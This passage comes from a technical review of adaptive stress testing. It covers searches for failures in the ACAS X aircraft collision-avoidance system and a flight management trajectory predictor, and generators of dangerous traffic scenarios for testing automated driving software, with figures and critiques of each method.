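| Steady, steady, dive (failure) | 0.00081 | −7.12 | −7.12 | 2.88 |
| Steady throughout (safe) | 0.729 | −0.32 | −3.32 | −3.32 |

When *R*ₑ is zero, the safe run has the highest total, so the search misses both failures. When *R*ₑ is above about 1.4, the two drifts have the highest total. They rank ahead of the dive at every value of *R*ₑ because they are about 11 times more probable.

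Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, note that testers generally set *R*ₑ to zero, which can work if the miss distance is large enough. Two aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision are always at least 100 feet apart, so a tester who measures in feet subtracts at least 100 points from every safe run. That penalty outweighs even an enormous difference in probability. If the tester measured in nautical miles, the penalty for the same 100 feet would be only 0.016 points, and *R*ₑ would have to make up the difference.

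### Testing a sealed program

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program that accepted sensor readings and returned advisories, but whose internal memory was hidden. The agent therefore couldn't save a situation halfway through an encounter and return to it later, as a step-by-step search requires. Lee and colleagues worked around this by letting the agent control the simulator's random numbers.

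A computer calculates "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. At each step the agent picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw the pilots' next manoeuvres from a probability model. The agent receives only the probability of those manoeuvres, whether a failure occurred and how close the aircraft came to each other. To return to an earlier state, the simulator restarts and replays the seeds that led to it in order. Engineers can reproduce a failure the same way, from a short list of seeds.

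This approach has some drawbacks. Neighbouring seeds can produce unrelated manoeuvres, so the agent cannot make a promising turn slightly tighter. It also draws rare manoeuvres only as often as the model does, and its advantage over random testing comes from keeping promising beginnings and trying many continuations. The method does not need access to the internals of the system under test, but the simulator around that system has to report the probability of each draw.

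The agent organises what it has tried as a tree. The starting situation is the root, and each branch is a seed. The algorithm is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go, and each run goes through four stages:

1. **Selection.** The agent starts at the root and follows seeds it has tried before. At each state it picks the seed with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *N*/*n*). *Q* is the average total reward that followed this seed, *N* is the number of visits to the state, *n* is the number of times the agent has tried the seed there, and *c* sets how much it explores.
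2. **Widening.** If the state has fewer than *kN*^α branches, the agent tries a new random seed instead of an old one.
3. **Rollout.** When the agent reaches a state that is not in the tree, it adds the state and then picks random seeds until the run ends.
4. **Update.** The algorithm uses the rewards from the run to adjust the averages of the seeds that the agent selected.

In the ACAS X tests, *c* was 100. Suppose the agent has visited a state 100 times. It has tried one seed there 25 times, with an average reward of −400, and a second seed four times, with an average of −450. The exploration term adds about 43 to the first and 107 to the second, giving −357 and −343, so the agent picks the second seed despite its worse average. The term shrinks each time a seed is tried, so if the second seed keeps earning low rewards, the agent goes back to the first.

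The widening rule is necessary because there are so many possible seeds that an agent could try a new one on every visit and never learn which were worth repeating. With Lee and colleagues' settings (*k* = 0.5 and α = 0.85), a state can have about 25 branches after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000.

The search often finds its best run during a rollout, and the tree does not store the later steps of rollouts, so the algorithm keeps a separate record of the best sequence so far. In theory, the search converges on the best possible sequence as the number of runs grows without limit, but a search of 2,000 runs has no such guarantee.

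### Two aircraft, both carrying ACAS X

In the first experiment, Lee and colleagues simulated encounters between two aircraft that carried the same prototype. They used the statistical model based on radar tracks to generate starting positions, speeds and headings that were likely to lead to a near mid-air collision. Each run lasted up to 50 one-second steps.

When there was no advisory, the pilots flew manoeuvres from the same statistical model, which the agent influenced through its seeds. After a first advisory, a pilot carried on as before for five seconds and then obeyed exactly. If ACAS X changed an advisory, the pilot took three seconds to respond. The advisories covered only vertical movement, so a pilot obeying one could still turn or change speed. The sensors had no random errors.

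The experiment assumed perfect sensors and pilots who followed the advice they were given, so any near mid-air collision had to come from the flight paths, the response delays and the advice itself.

The agent had 2,000 runs for each of 100 encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the encounters. This 18% does not measure the failure rate in normal flight, because the starting positions were dangerous and the agent was searching for failures. Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by hand and described several patterns.

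In some encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting. In one, ACAS X issued an advisory for the first aircraft to climb. By the time its pilot responded, it had passed below the other aircraft, so climbing took it back towards that aircraft. ACAS X then reversed the advisory, but the pilot's delay left too little time, and the near mid-air collision occurred 36 seconds into the encounter.

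Other failures involved very fast turns. ACAS X has to estimate the other aircraft's motion from its distance, direction and altitude, and a sharp turn quickly shortens the time left to avoid a collision. In one case, one aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended steeply. Lee and colleagues judged this combination very unlikely in operation.

They said the same of simulated pilots who flew opposite to ACAS X's advice during the response delay and only then complied. ACAS X seemed to resolve most such cases, and failures generally occurred only when the manoeuvre was very aggressive.

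In the last pattern, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different altitudes when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other, too late for any advisory to help. Lee and colleagues considered this extremely unlikely, and even rarer than their model predicted, because ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic well before it issues an advisory and the simulator did not model how those warnings would change the pilots' behaviour. The designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier in case this happened, but it would then issue more needless alerts in ordinary traffic.

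The altitude crossings are the most useful of the two-aircraft results because Lee and colleagues did not dismiss them in this way. However, most failures had more than one cause. In the example above, the aircraft were also turning towards each other, and the first had made two vertical manoeuvres before it received any advice.

The search is better at finding candidate failures for engineers than at ranking them, because the model's probability densities are a poor guide to which failures matter most. The model gave the altitude crossing a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ and the fast turn, which the experts considered very unlikely, a density of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The turn's density is about 12 times higher, but this does not show that the turn is 12 times more likely, because the crossing took 36 seconds and the turn 48, and densities for sequences of different lengths are not directly comparable.

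### Three aircraft and a circle of instructions

In the second experiment, three aircraft started at equally spaced points on a circle and headed for its centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. The agent had 1,000 runs per encounter and found a near mid-air collision in 25 of the 100 encounters. This experiment used different starting positions and half as many runs as the first, so the 25% rate can't be used to measure how much danger a third aircraft adds.

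One group of failures revealed a real weakness in how the aircraft coordinate. ACAS X decides which aircraft should climb and which should descend one pair at a time. As Katz and colleagues explain, one aircraft in each pair takes the lead and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb". When three aircraft are involved, one may receive conflicting messages, in which case it normally stays level while the others pass above and below it.

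The agent found encounters in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages. This can happen when pairwise instructions form a circle. Suppose the first aircraft has to pass above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. Each then has to be above one aircraft and below another, and no arrangement satisfies all three instructions. In the simulation, ACAS X assigned all three aircraft the same vertical rate, so they kept converging without gaining vertical distance.

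The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem when Lee and colleagues reported it. They and the TCAS developers considered it rare but important and were working on it. The result is still good evidence for the method, because the agent found a design problem without any information about how the coordination worked.

In another failure, an aircraft was caught between one below it and one closing from above. Lee and colleagues were unsure whether any advice could have resolved that encounter.

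### The comparison with random testing

Lee and colleagues also ran the two-aircraft encounters with random testing. They gave both methods the same computing time because the tree search does extra calculations between runs. On a laptop, the tree search found near mid-air collisions in more of the 100 encounters as the time limit increased. Random testing found none at any time limit they tried.

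The experiment shows that guided search was much better than chance for this problem, but chance is the weakest baseline. The experiment did not include optimisation methods such as simulated annealing, which might also have found many of these failures, so it does not show whether tree search was the best guide.

### Where the new system fails and the old one does not

ACAS X was going to replace TCAS, so the FAA also needed to know whether ACAS X would introduce failures that TCAS avoided. An average can hide these new failures. If ACAS X removed ten failures and introduced four, the total would still fall by six. The same problem arises whenever a developer replaces one version of a car's planner with another.

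Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, extended the method to look for such cases. They ran two copies of the simulator side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and gave both the same seeds. The agent's final reward depended on both outcomes:

| | If the run fails | If the run ends safely |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | +*R*ₑ | −*d*₁ |
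| TCAS | −*R*ₑ | +*d*₂ |

The agent's reward also included the log probabilities from both simulators. This reward was highest when ACAS X failed and TCAS kept the aircraft far apart. The tree search needed no changes because it treated the two simulators as one.

Rewarding TCAS's miss distance weakens the search for the most likely failure. Suppose ACAS X fails in two encounters, and TCAS keeps the aircraft 3,000 feet apart in one and 1,000 feet apart in the other. If distance is measured in feet, the first encounter earns 2,000 more points. Being a billion times less probable would lower its score by only about 21 points. The method is therefore good at finding dramatic differences between two systems, but its top result may not be the most probable failure.

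The comparison is also inexact, because the same seeds produce the same manoeuvres only until ACAS X and TCAS give different advice. After that, the two simulations are in different states, so the same seed can produce different manoeuvres, which could partly explain a difference in outcome.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations at three hours each on one processor, or about 8,100 processor-hours in total. They added a heavy penalty for pilots who accelerated hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X team already knew about those failures and wanted to see others. They kept the ten best runs from each search, 27,000 in all. In 28 of these, ACAS X had a near mid-air collision and TCAS did not. The 28 came from only ten starting situations, and the researchers considered all of them operationally rare.

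In the most troubling example, ACAS X's advice made matters worse. Two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both to level off, but the vertical distance between them would shrink by about 700 feet during the five-second delay alone. The aircraft crossed in altitude, and ACAS X then strengthened its advice in the original direction, which now brought them back together. In the TCAS simulation, neither aircraft received an advisory, and they passed without a near mid-air collision.

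Several other failures happened because ACAS X waited longer than TCAS to alert the pilots. In one, the aircraft were initially heading away from each other but turning inwards, and ACAS X issued its advice nine seconds before the near mid-air collision. The pilots took five seconds to react, and in the remaining four, an aircraft in level flight that accelerates as the pilot model prescribes climbs or descends only about 60 feet. The advice also required each aircraft to pass through the other's altitude first. TCAS alerted both pilots earlier and resolved the encounter. However, it is unclear how two aircraft would have got into those starting positions.

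ACAS X is designed to alert late because waiting avoids many unnecessary alerts. The search showed the risk of waiting when an encounter changes quickly, but the designers still had to decide whether avoiding unnecessary alerts justified that risk.

Lee and colleagues later reversed the experiment and searched for encounters in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. With the same number of searches, they found 39 failures from 22 starting situations. Starting situations are the better basis for comparison because several runs from one start may be minor variations of the same failure. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, chance would produce a split as uneven as 22 to 10 about one time in 20, so the result is moderate evidence in favour of ACAS X.

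Changes of advice were a particular problem for TCAS. In one encounter, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issued its first advisories just as they crossed in altitude. Obeying the advice brought them closer together vertically. TCAS reversed it, but the aircraft crossed again during the response delay, making the new advice wrong too. They crossed a third time and had a near mid-air collision. ACAS X gave its advice slightly earlier and did not change it. Lee and colleagues suggest that its better tracking may have helped, because altitude reports come in steps of 25 feet and both systems have to estimate how fast the other aircraft is climbing or descending.

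### The overall record of ACAS X

MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran much larger random simulations to compare how often each system failed, using the same version of ACAS X as the differential tests. Lee and colleagues reproduce the results.

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, first set (6 million encounters) | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| The same, second set (75 million encounters) | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
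| The same, third set (100,000 encounters) | 411 | 187 | 54% |
| Alerts in 293,101 encounters, counted by aircraft | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Reversed advisories in the same encounters | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

The rates differ widely between sets because each set contains a different mixture of encounters, and none of the rates is per flight. ACAS X still had the lower collision risk in all three sets, and it issued about half as many alerts in a separate set. The 28 failures that only ACAS X had are consistent with this, because they are among the new failures it introduced while reducing the total.

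RTCA, an American organisation that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as a standard in September 2018. Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the case for certification. They do not describe any change to the logic prompted by their findings, so the clearest benefit was a better understanding of the remaining risk. Other researchers addressed the same risk with formal proofs about parts of ACAS X. Katz and colleagues describe a 15-month process in which the developers alternated between testing the logic in simulation and adjusting it. Knowing the sequence of events that led to a failure is useful in that kind of work.

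### Flight plans that confuse the autopilot's route

Moss and colleagues applied the method to a different kind of aircraft software, the trajectory predictor in a commercial flight management system that was still in development. A flight management system turns a flight plan into a detailed route for the autopilot. The trajectory predictor receives a list of waypoints and the winds along the way, and calculates the straight lines and curved turns that the aircraft will follow.

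The researchers looked for turns whose stated length did not match their geometry. A turn with radius *r* through an angle α (in radians) should be α*r* long. If the length in the predictor's output differed from this by more than 10 feet, the run counted as a failure. Such an error could send the autopilot past the end of a turn.

The predictor needs a complete flight plan before it can calculate anything, so the agent could not disturb it step by step during a flight. Moss and colleagues instead had the agent build the plan one waypoint at a time, choosing seeds that set the wind at each waypoint and the waypoint's direction and distance from the previous one. They ran the predictor only after all 12 waypoints were in place, which also saved time because each calculation was slow.

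They also changed the reward. A safe run scored log *p* − *d*, and a failure scored 100 times that amount. The term *d* becomes more negative as the error in the turn grows, so the agent could get a higher reward for more severe failures.

This reward can score a mild failure below a safe flight plan. A plan with a log-probability of −100 and an error of 12 feet, just over the limit, has a *d* of about −18, so log *p* − *d* is −82, and multiplying by 100 gives roughly −8,200. A safe plan with the same probability and a *d* of 400 scores much higher, at −500. For a plan this improbable, the multiplier helps only when the error exceeds about 27 feet. The problem probably mattered little here, because the failures that the search found were mostly far larger, but a tester who copied the formula could miss small errors. Moss and colleagues warn that the formula may not suit every problem.

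They compared four methods on flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with 5,000 runs each. One alternative was the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts the distribution it samples from to match its best results so far. Another drew real routes from a navigation database, which is how the developers already looked for failures.

| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | Run with the first failure |
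|---|---|---|
| Routes from the navigation database | 0 | none |
| Random testing | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |

The 4,394 failures are not 4,394 defects. Once the search had found a failure, it spent most of its remaining runs on similar flight plans in order to find a more probable version. The first failure is a fairer measure of how quickly each method finds something, and there the advantage over random testing was only about twofold, in a single comparison. The failures from adaptive stress testing were also about 13 times as probable as those from random testing. (Moss and colleagues define this figure as a ratio of logarithms, but the values they report make sense only as ratios of probabilities.)

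Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. Adaptive stress testing also found some failures that the other methods missed, in which the waypoints were close together but not identical. In one, the two waypoints were 486 feet apart, in a plan where the spacing was typically about 50 nautical miles. The predicted turn ran about three nautical miles past its intended end.

It is unclear how much this would matter in flight. The database routes produced no failures, and their largest error comes to about two inches, so ordinary routes seem to be safe from this defect. Moss and colleagues say engineers would have to run each failure through the complete flight management system, with a simulated aircraft, to see its effect on a flight. But the developers learned about inputs their usual search had not covered, while the software was still easy to change. *Algorithms for Efficient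 Validation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, 2021) defines three more failures to look for in the same predictor: kinks where a turn should join a straight line smoothly, gaps in the route, and errors in the course direction.

### Newer targets in the air and at sea

Katz and colleagues list driving systems and large language models among the later uses of adaptive stress testing. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the method to look for likely failures in ship systems, and cites the ACAS X tests as one of the method's most notable applications.

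The ACAS X experiments assumed perfect sensors, but recent work on flight has paid more attention to what the software perceives. JuliaCon's *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), a talk for programmers, uses a teaching example in which two aircraft are on a collision course and a series of observation errors misleads the controller that should keep them apart. The disturbances are the observation errors, so a search could find a failure even if both pilots flew predictably.

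*AutoODD* (2025) tests a real system that detects other aircraft in camera images. The system takes two consecutive greyscale frames and returns a list of tracked objects. Its failures may depend on particular combinations of weather, light, cloud and background, such as a small aircraft against a snowy mountain. The search uses an optimisation method that fits a statistical model to earlier results, rather than adaptive stress testing. The researchers planted no faults in the system, so any failure the search finds already existed in the detector.

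## Generating traffic that makes a driving system fail

Adaptive stress testing moved from aircraft to cars in 2018, with a study of a simulated crosswalk. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, gave a search algorithm control of the pedestrians and the car's sensor errors, and rewarded it for making the car hit a pedestrian.

### A car, a crosswalk and false readings

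The car approached the crosswalk at 25 mph on an otherwise empty road. It followed a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Koren and colleagues changed the formula to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead, so the car stopped at the crosswalk. The car ignored pedestrians who had not yet stepped into the road. The researchers knew this was unsafe, but they wanted only to test the search.

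At each time step, the search chose six numbers for each pedestrian: her acceleration along and across the road, and the errors in the car's measurements of her position and speed in those two directions. It could therefore combine an odd movement with a false reading. In the probability model, pedestrians usually held their course and sensors were usually right. The model did not include pedestrians' reactions to the car, so turning towards a moving car was as likely as turning away from it.

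The reward was a variation on the one for aircraft. A collision scored zero. A run without a collision lost at least 10,000 points, and more if the pedestrian ended far from the car. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), this distance term speeds up training because it draws the pedestrian towards the car early in the search. Each disturbance also subtracted ln(1 + *M*) from the reward, where *M* is the disturbance's distance from its expected value in standard deviations.

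This penalty is a poor substitute for probability. Under the normal distribution that the study assumed, a disturbance of *M* standard deviations lowers the log probability by *M*²/2. The penalty should therefore be 50 for one disturbance of ten standard deviations and 5 in total for ten disturbances of one standard deviation. The study's formula gives 2.4 and 6.9, which reverses the order. The search could choose one violent movement over a series of small ones that are far more likely under its own model.

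Koren and colleagues compared the tree search from the aircraft tests with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy. The network received each pedestrian's position and speed relative to the car, and its output set the average disturbance. The tree search did not receive this information and only picked seeds.

| Situation | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Best score, tree search | Best score, deep learning |
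|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the centre of the lane | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 m away | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Deep reinforcement learning found a higher-scoring collision than tree search every time. Part of the difference came from tiny sensor errors that tree search could not reduce to exactly zero, but deep reinforcement learning still scored higher when the researchers ignored those errors.

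Deep learning's advantage in speed is less clear. The table gives the average number of steps that one tree search took to find a collision. Koren and colleagues multiply these averages by 100, to represent the work needed for confidence in the result, and conclude that deep learning needs less than 1% as many steps. Compared with a single tree search, deep learning was about 6 and 16 times faster in two situations, and 43 times slower in the easiest one. The tree search's count also stops when it finds a collision, while the network's count continues until it settles on a solution.

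In the first situation, the pedestrian walked into the road and turned towards the car. In the second, she started further back and only had to walk straight ahead, because the car ignored her until she was in the road, when it had very little time to respond. In the third, there were two pedestrians, and the car hit the one who had started further from it. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrians for the first and third collisions, so these gave them no reason to change the car. The second suggested a clear repair, which was to make the car look for people beyond the kerb.

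Critics of these tests object that the simulated people may behave as no real person would, that the car may have had no way to avoid the collision, and that the search may keep finding the same failure. Researchers have since developed methods to address each problem.

### Counting only collisions that are the car's fault

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that a test is valid only if testers can attribute the collision to the system under test. Many generators still don't account for this. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) criticises existing methods for maximising the probability of a collision without considering whether the car could have avoided it.

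Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, included fault in their definition of failure. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everybody obeyed them. The rules set minimum safe distances lengthwise and sideways, based on speed, braking and response time. With the study's settings, a car travelling at 11 metres per second needs about 9 metres to stop for a pedestrian ahead.

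A situation is dangerous once the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short, and the car then has to respond in the direction that became unsafe last. If a pedestrian is already in the car's path as it approaches, the lengthwise distance becomes unsafe last, so the car has to brake hard. If she walks into the side of a passing car, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, and the car only has to avoid moving towards her.

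Under the new reward, a collision counted as a failure only if the car had broken these rules in more than a set fraction of the time steps. (The printed formula also gives a lower score to safe runs in which the car broke more rules, presumably by mistake, since the researchers wanted to encourage such runs.) Corso and colleagues trained one search with the old reward and one with the new, then drew 1,000 runs from each. With the old reward, the most common collision was one in which the car had broken no rule. With the new reward, the car had broken the rules in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one collision, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

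Whether the car is judged to have broken the rules depends on the response time assumed and on which rules are applied. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car had no delay. With a delay of half a second, the safe distance at the same speed grows from 9 metres to about 15. They also used only the distance rules, which cover how the car behaves once a collision is imminent, so a car that approached too fast but then braked as hard as it could might break none of them.

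### Rewarding a new kind of failure

To stop the search from finding similar failures repeatedly, Corso and colleagues gave each failure a bonus that was larger the further its path was from those of earlier failures. They measured the distance between two paths by dividing each into the same number of segments and averaging the distances between the centres of corresponding segments. They tried this with two cars, one behind the other, and two pedestrians, and set the tree search to find 25 failures.

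| Type of failure | Old reward | Reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the old reward, all 25 failures were versions of one event, in which the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to it. With the bonus and the same number of iterations, ten of the 25 pointed to possible weaknesses in the driving. The pedestrian still caused the other 15, because the bonus depends on the shape of the path and not on the cause of the failure. If pedestrians walk into a stationary car from two different directions, the collisions count as different failures. Corso and colleagues left combining this bonus with the RSS rules for later work.

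Repetition remains a problem. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (2026) presents another method designed mainly to produce variety.

### SaFeR: choosing among a traffic model's likely moves

The complaint about unrealistic behaviour is harder to answer, because doing so requires a model of how people drive. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, note that popular simulators typically move the other vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded trips. A replayed vehicle cannot react to the car under test. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) points out that too much realism can also make failures hard to cause, because it limits the search to ordinary behaviour.

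*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model of ordinary traffic and changes the behaviour of one vehicle. The model predicts each vehicle's next move much as a language model predicts the next word. Each move combines one of 63 accelerations with one of 63 turning rates, giving 3,969 possible moves. The researchers trained the model on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic.

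Every half second, SaFeR takes the model's 20 most probable moves for the chosen vehicle. It picks the one that brings this vehicle closest to the car under test, as long as the car could still avoid a collision. SaFeR heavily penalizes moves that would make a collision unavoidable, so it picks one only when it has no better option.

A collision is avoidable if some way of driving would keep the two vehicles more than 0.3 metres apart for the rest of the run. In symbols, the value of a situation *s* is

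*V*(*s*) = min_π max_*t* *h*(*s*_*t*),

where π is a way of driving the car, and *h* is −1 when the vehicles are far enough apart and 16 when they are not. If *V* is positive, even the best driving ends with the vehicles too close. Calculating *V* exactly would mean trying every way of driving, so Cui and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it from 300,000 simulated interactions.

The restriction to 20 moves applies to each half second separately, so a vehicle that makes an unusual but plausible move every time could still follow a path that no real driver would. The results also depend heavily on the number of moves allowed. With 10 moves to choose from, SaFeR caused collisions in only 20% of scenes. With 50, it caused them in 79%, but the vehicle's speeds differed from the recorded speeds about three times as much as they did with 20.

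The tests used Waymax, a simulator built for recorded driving data, and 1,000 scenes from each of two datasets. Cui and colleagues ran each scene in two ways. For the collision rate, the car under test replayed its recorded path and did not react. For the solution rate, a research planner called DiffusionPlanner drove the car and tried to get through safely. These are the results on the Waymo data:

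| Generator | How it produces danger | Collision rate | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGentS | adjusts paths step by step to cause a collision | 73.3% | 51.0% |
| FREA | steers the search by what the car can still avoid | 53.6% | 71.9% |
| SAFE-SIM | guides a diffusion model | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| Adv-BMT | works backwards from a collision | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| SaFeR | picks among likely moves | 76.1% | 86.5% |

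SaFeR's vehicle also had the most realistic speeds and accelerations of the five. Without the check on avoidability, its collision rate rose to 82.7% and its solution rate fell to 52.7%.

Cui and colleagues conclude that most of Adv-BMT's collisions were theoretically unavoidable, but a low solution rate shows only that DiffusionPlanner failed. Crashes that the planner should have avoided also lower the rate, and those are the crashes testers hope to find. SaFeR's high rate shows that most of its scenes were solvable, but also that DiffusionPlanner rarely failed in them. The scenes may suit DiffusionPlanner because some of the 300,000 training interactions came from it.

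A better check of whether a collision was avoidable would not rely on one planner's success. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) counts a scene as valid only if the collision is independently judged avoidable. It also describes an earlier generator, STRIVE, which searches separately for a safe path for the car. If it finds one, that path proves that the simulated collision was avoidable.

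### ScenePilot: solvable scenes that the controller fails

In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for scenes that are physically solvable but make the driving software fail. They use reinforcement learning to control the surrounding traffic, and compute two scores every tenth of a second. One comes from a small neural network trained to predict how close the tested controller is to a collision. The other, σ, estimates whether any combination of braking and steering could still prevent a collision.

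To calculate σ, they take the RSS safe distances and remove the response time, which leaves the distance a car needs if it brakes immediately and as hard as it can. They then subtract the actual gap and allow for how far the car could still move aside. If σ is below a chosen threshold or about to fall below it, the search learns to make the scene solvable again. Otherwise, it learns to make the scene more dangerous.

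The threshold controls how difficult the scenes are. Near zero, the car has almost no margin. During training, about 38% of runs had collisions when the threshold was between 0 and 0.1, compared with 7% between 0.3 and 0.35 and none at 0.35. The search cycles through eight thresholds in this range, with more of them near zero, so that it does not produce only the most extreme scenes.

A positive σ does not prove that the car could avoid the crash. The formula adds the squares of the lengthwise and sideways shortfalls, takes the square root, and subtracts it from 1. A car that lacks 60% of the room it needs in each direction therefore scores about 0.15 and counts as able to avoid the crash.

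In other cases the score is too strict. Ruan and colleagues assume that the car can brake at no more than 3 m/s², so it needs about 17 metres to stop from 10 m/s. The RSS settings of Corso and colleagues imply a stopping distance of about 7 metres. If the car hit somebody standing 12 metres ahead, it would be at fault for not stopping under Corso and colleagues' settings, but under Ruan and colleagues' assumption braking could not have prevented the collision.

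The main tests used SafeBench, a benchmark that runs in the CARLA driving simulator, with eight traffic situations on ten routes each. Ruan and colleagues trained the traffic on each route for 3,000 runs against one controller, kept the ten most dangerous runs and replayed them with three controllers. With ScenePilot, the car collided in 89.3% of the replays, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the next-best generator, and between 58% and 82% for the other six. ScenePilot also produced fewer physically impossible moments before the crash than ChatScene.

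These controllers were easy to make fail. Each received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its rate of turning, and whether there was a vehicle in front. None of these indicates a car approaching from the side, so many of the crashes may show only that the controller couldn't detect the danger.

A smaller experiment also used more capable software. Ruan and colleagues generated 100 left turns across traffic against CARLA's built-in autopilot, then replayed them with seven driving systems. They did the same with an older generator, KING.

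| Driving software | Collisions in KING's scenes | Collisions in ScenePilot's scenes |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA autopilot | 9% | 11% |
| AIM-BEV, a planner given exact data about the scene | 0% | 15% |
| TransFuser, a planner that uses raw sensor data | 4% | 16% |
| CARLA's rule-based driver | 77% | 77% |
| TD3 controller | 20% | 57% |
| SAC controller | 60% | 79% |
| PPO controller | 96% | 88% |

ScenePilot's average rate was higher, at 49% against 38%. But its rate ranged from 11% to 88% depending on the driving software, so the choice of software mattered much more than the choice between these two generators.

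Ruan and colleagues also measured variety. They divided the possible combinations of danger and solvability into 1,600 cells and counted how many contained a solvable moment from a failed run. In the red-light situation, ScenePilot covered 21% of the cells, compared with 10% when it used only the danger score and 8% with only σ. They acknowledge that the routes were fixed and that most of the variety came from a short period around the crash.

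### SafePlanner: searching with the source code open

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests Baidu Apollo 7.0, open-source driving software that the paper describes as production-grade. The testing is white-box, because the researchers read the planner's code before designing the tests.

Apollo sorts every moment of driving into one of 14 types of scene, such as following a lane or turning left at traffic lights, and runs a different sequence of planning steps for each type. Its code allows 80 transitions between scenes, including staying in the same one. Kim and colleagues could test 30 of these transitions in their simulator, and combined them with 32 behaviours of a second vehicle, such as cutting in from the left while slowing down. They took the categories of behaviour from an international standard for driving tests, and left out behaviours that would only move the second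 vehicle further away.

A genetic algorithm started with 712 scenarios. It changed the second vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed, and kept the scenarios with the best scores. The score combined the average distance between the vehicles with how far the car strayed from the centre and direction of its lane. Average distance is a weak guide to collisions because one very close pass in a long run hardly changes it.

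A run failed if the car hit something, stood still for too long or did not complete its mission. In 20,635 tests, Kim and colleagues recorded 520 failures, or 2.5%. They sorted these by hand into 156 distinct cases and traced them to 15 causes, 14 of which were previously unknown. In 407 of the 520 failures, the car got stuck, failed to make an emergency stop or did not finish its task, without crashing. The other 113 included collisions, but the published categories do not separate all the collisions from cases in which the car only stopped.

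In one failure, the car waited at a stop sign forever. Apollo stops a car by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and only the code for stop-sign scenes can remove a stop sign's wall. After failing to change lanes, the car was calculating a new route, which made the planner classify the scene again. By then the front of the car was past the line, so the planner classified the scene as lane following, which left the wall in place.

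In another case, the car hit a stationary vehicle that it had detected reliably from about 20 metres away. It needed only about 6.5 metres to stop, but the part of the planner that smooths the path for comfort prevented it from braking fully.

Kim and colleagues wrote repairs for four of the 15 causes. The repairs eliminated those failures, and the researchers saw no side effects. Such a repair is better evidence that a failure was avoidable than a score or another planner's success, because the same software gets through the same scenario once corrected.

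Kim and colleagues didn't compare SafePlanner with any other published tool, because they considered the other tools' testing scope too different. In nine-hour runs, random scenarios exposed four distinct faults, 40% of the number SafePlanner found. Versions of SafePlanner that lacked either the code-based scenarios or the genetic algorithm found 30% fewer than the full method. The tests included only one other vehicle, which always travelled in the same direction as the car, so they could not have found failures involving pedestrians or oncoming traffic.

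### Twenty tests from crash reports

*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) starts from real crashes rather than invented dangers. American regulators collect reports on crashes of automated cars, each with standard fields, such as the type of road, and a written account. Parashar and Fan began with 2,295 reports and removed those with a censored account, which left 1,911. They then kept the 235 in which both vehicles were going straight or turning left or right, because their simulator could easily reproduce those movements.

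They assumed they could run only 20 tests, so they used an algorithm to group the 235 crashes into 20 clusters. For each cluster, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rewrote the accounts as a single description, turned the description into speeds, positions and manoeuvres for the MetaDrive simulator, and adjusted the scenario after a trial run to bring the vehicles closer together. The Intelligent Driver Model controlled the car. The crosswalk study had used a modified version of the same model.

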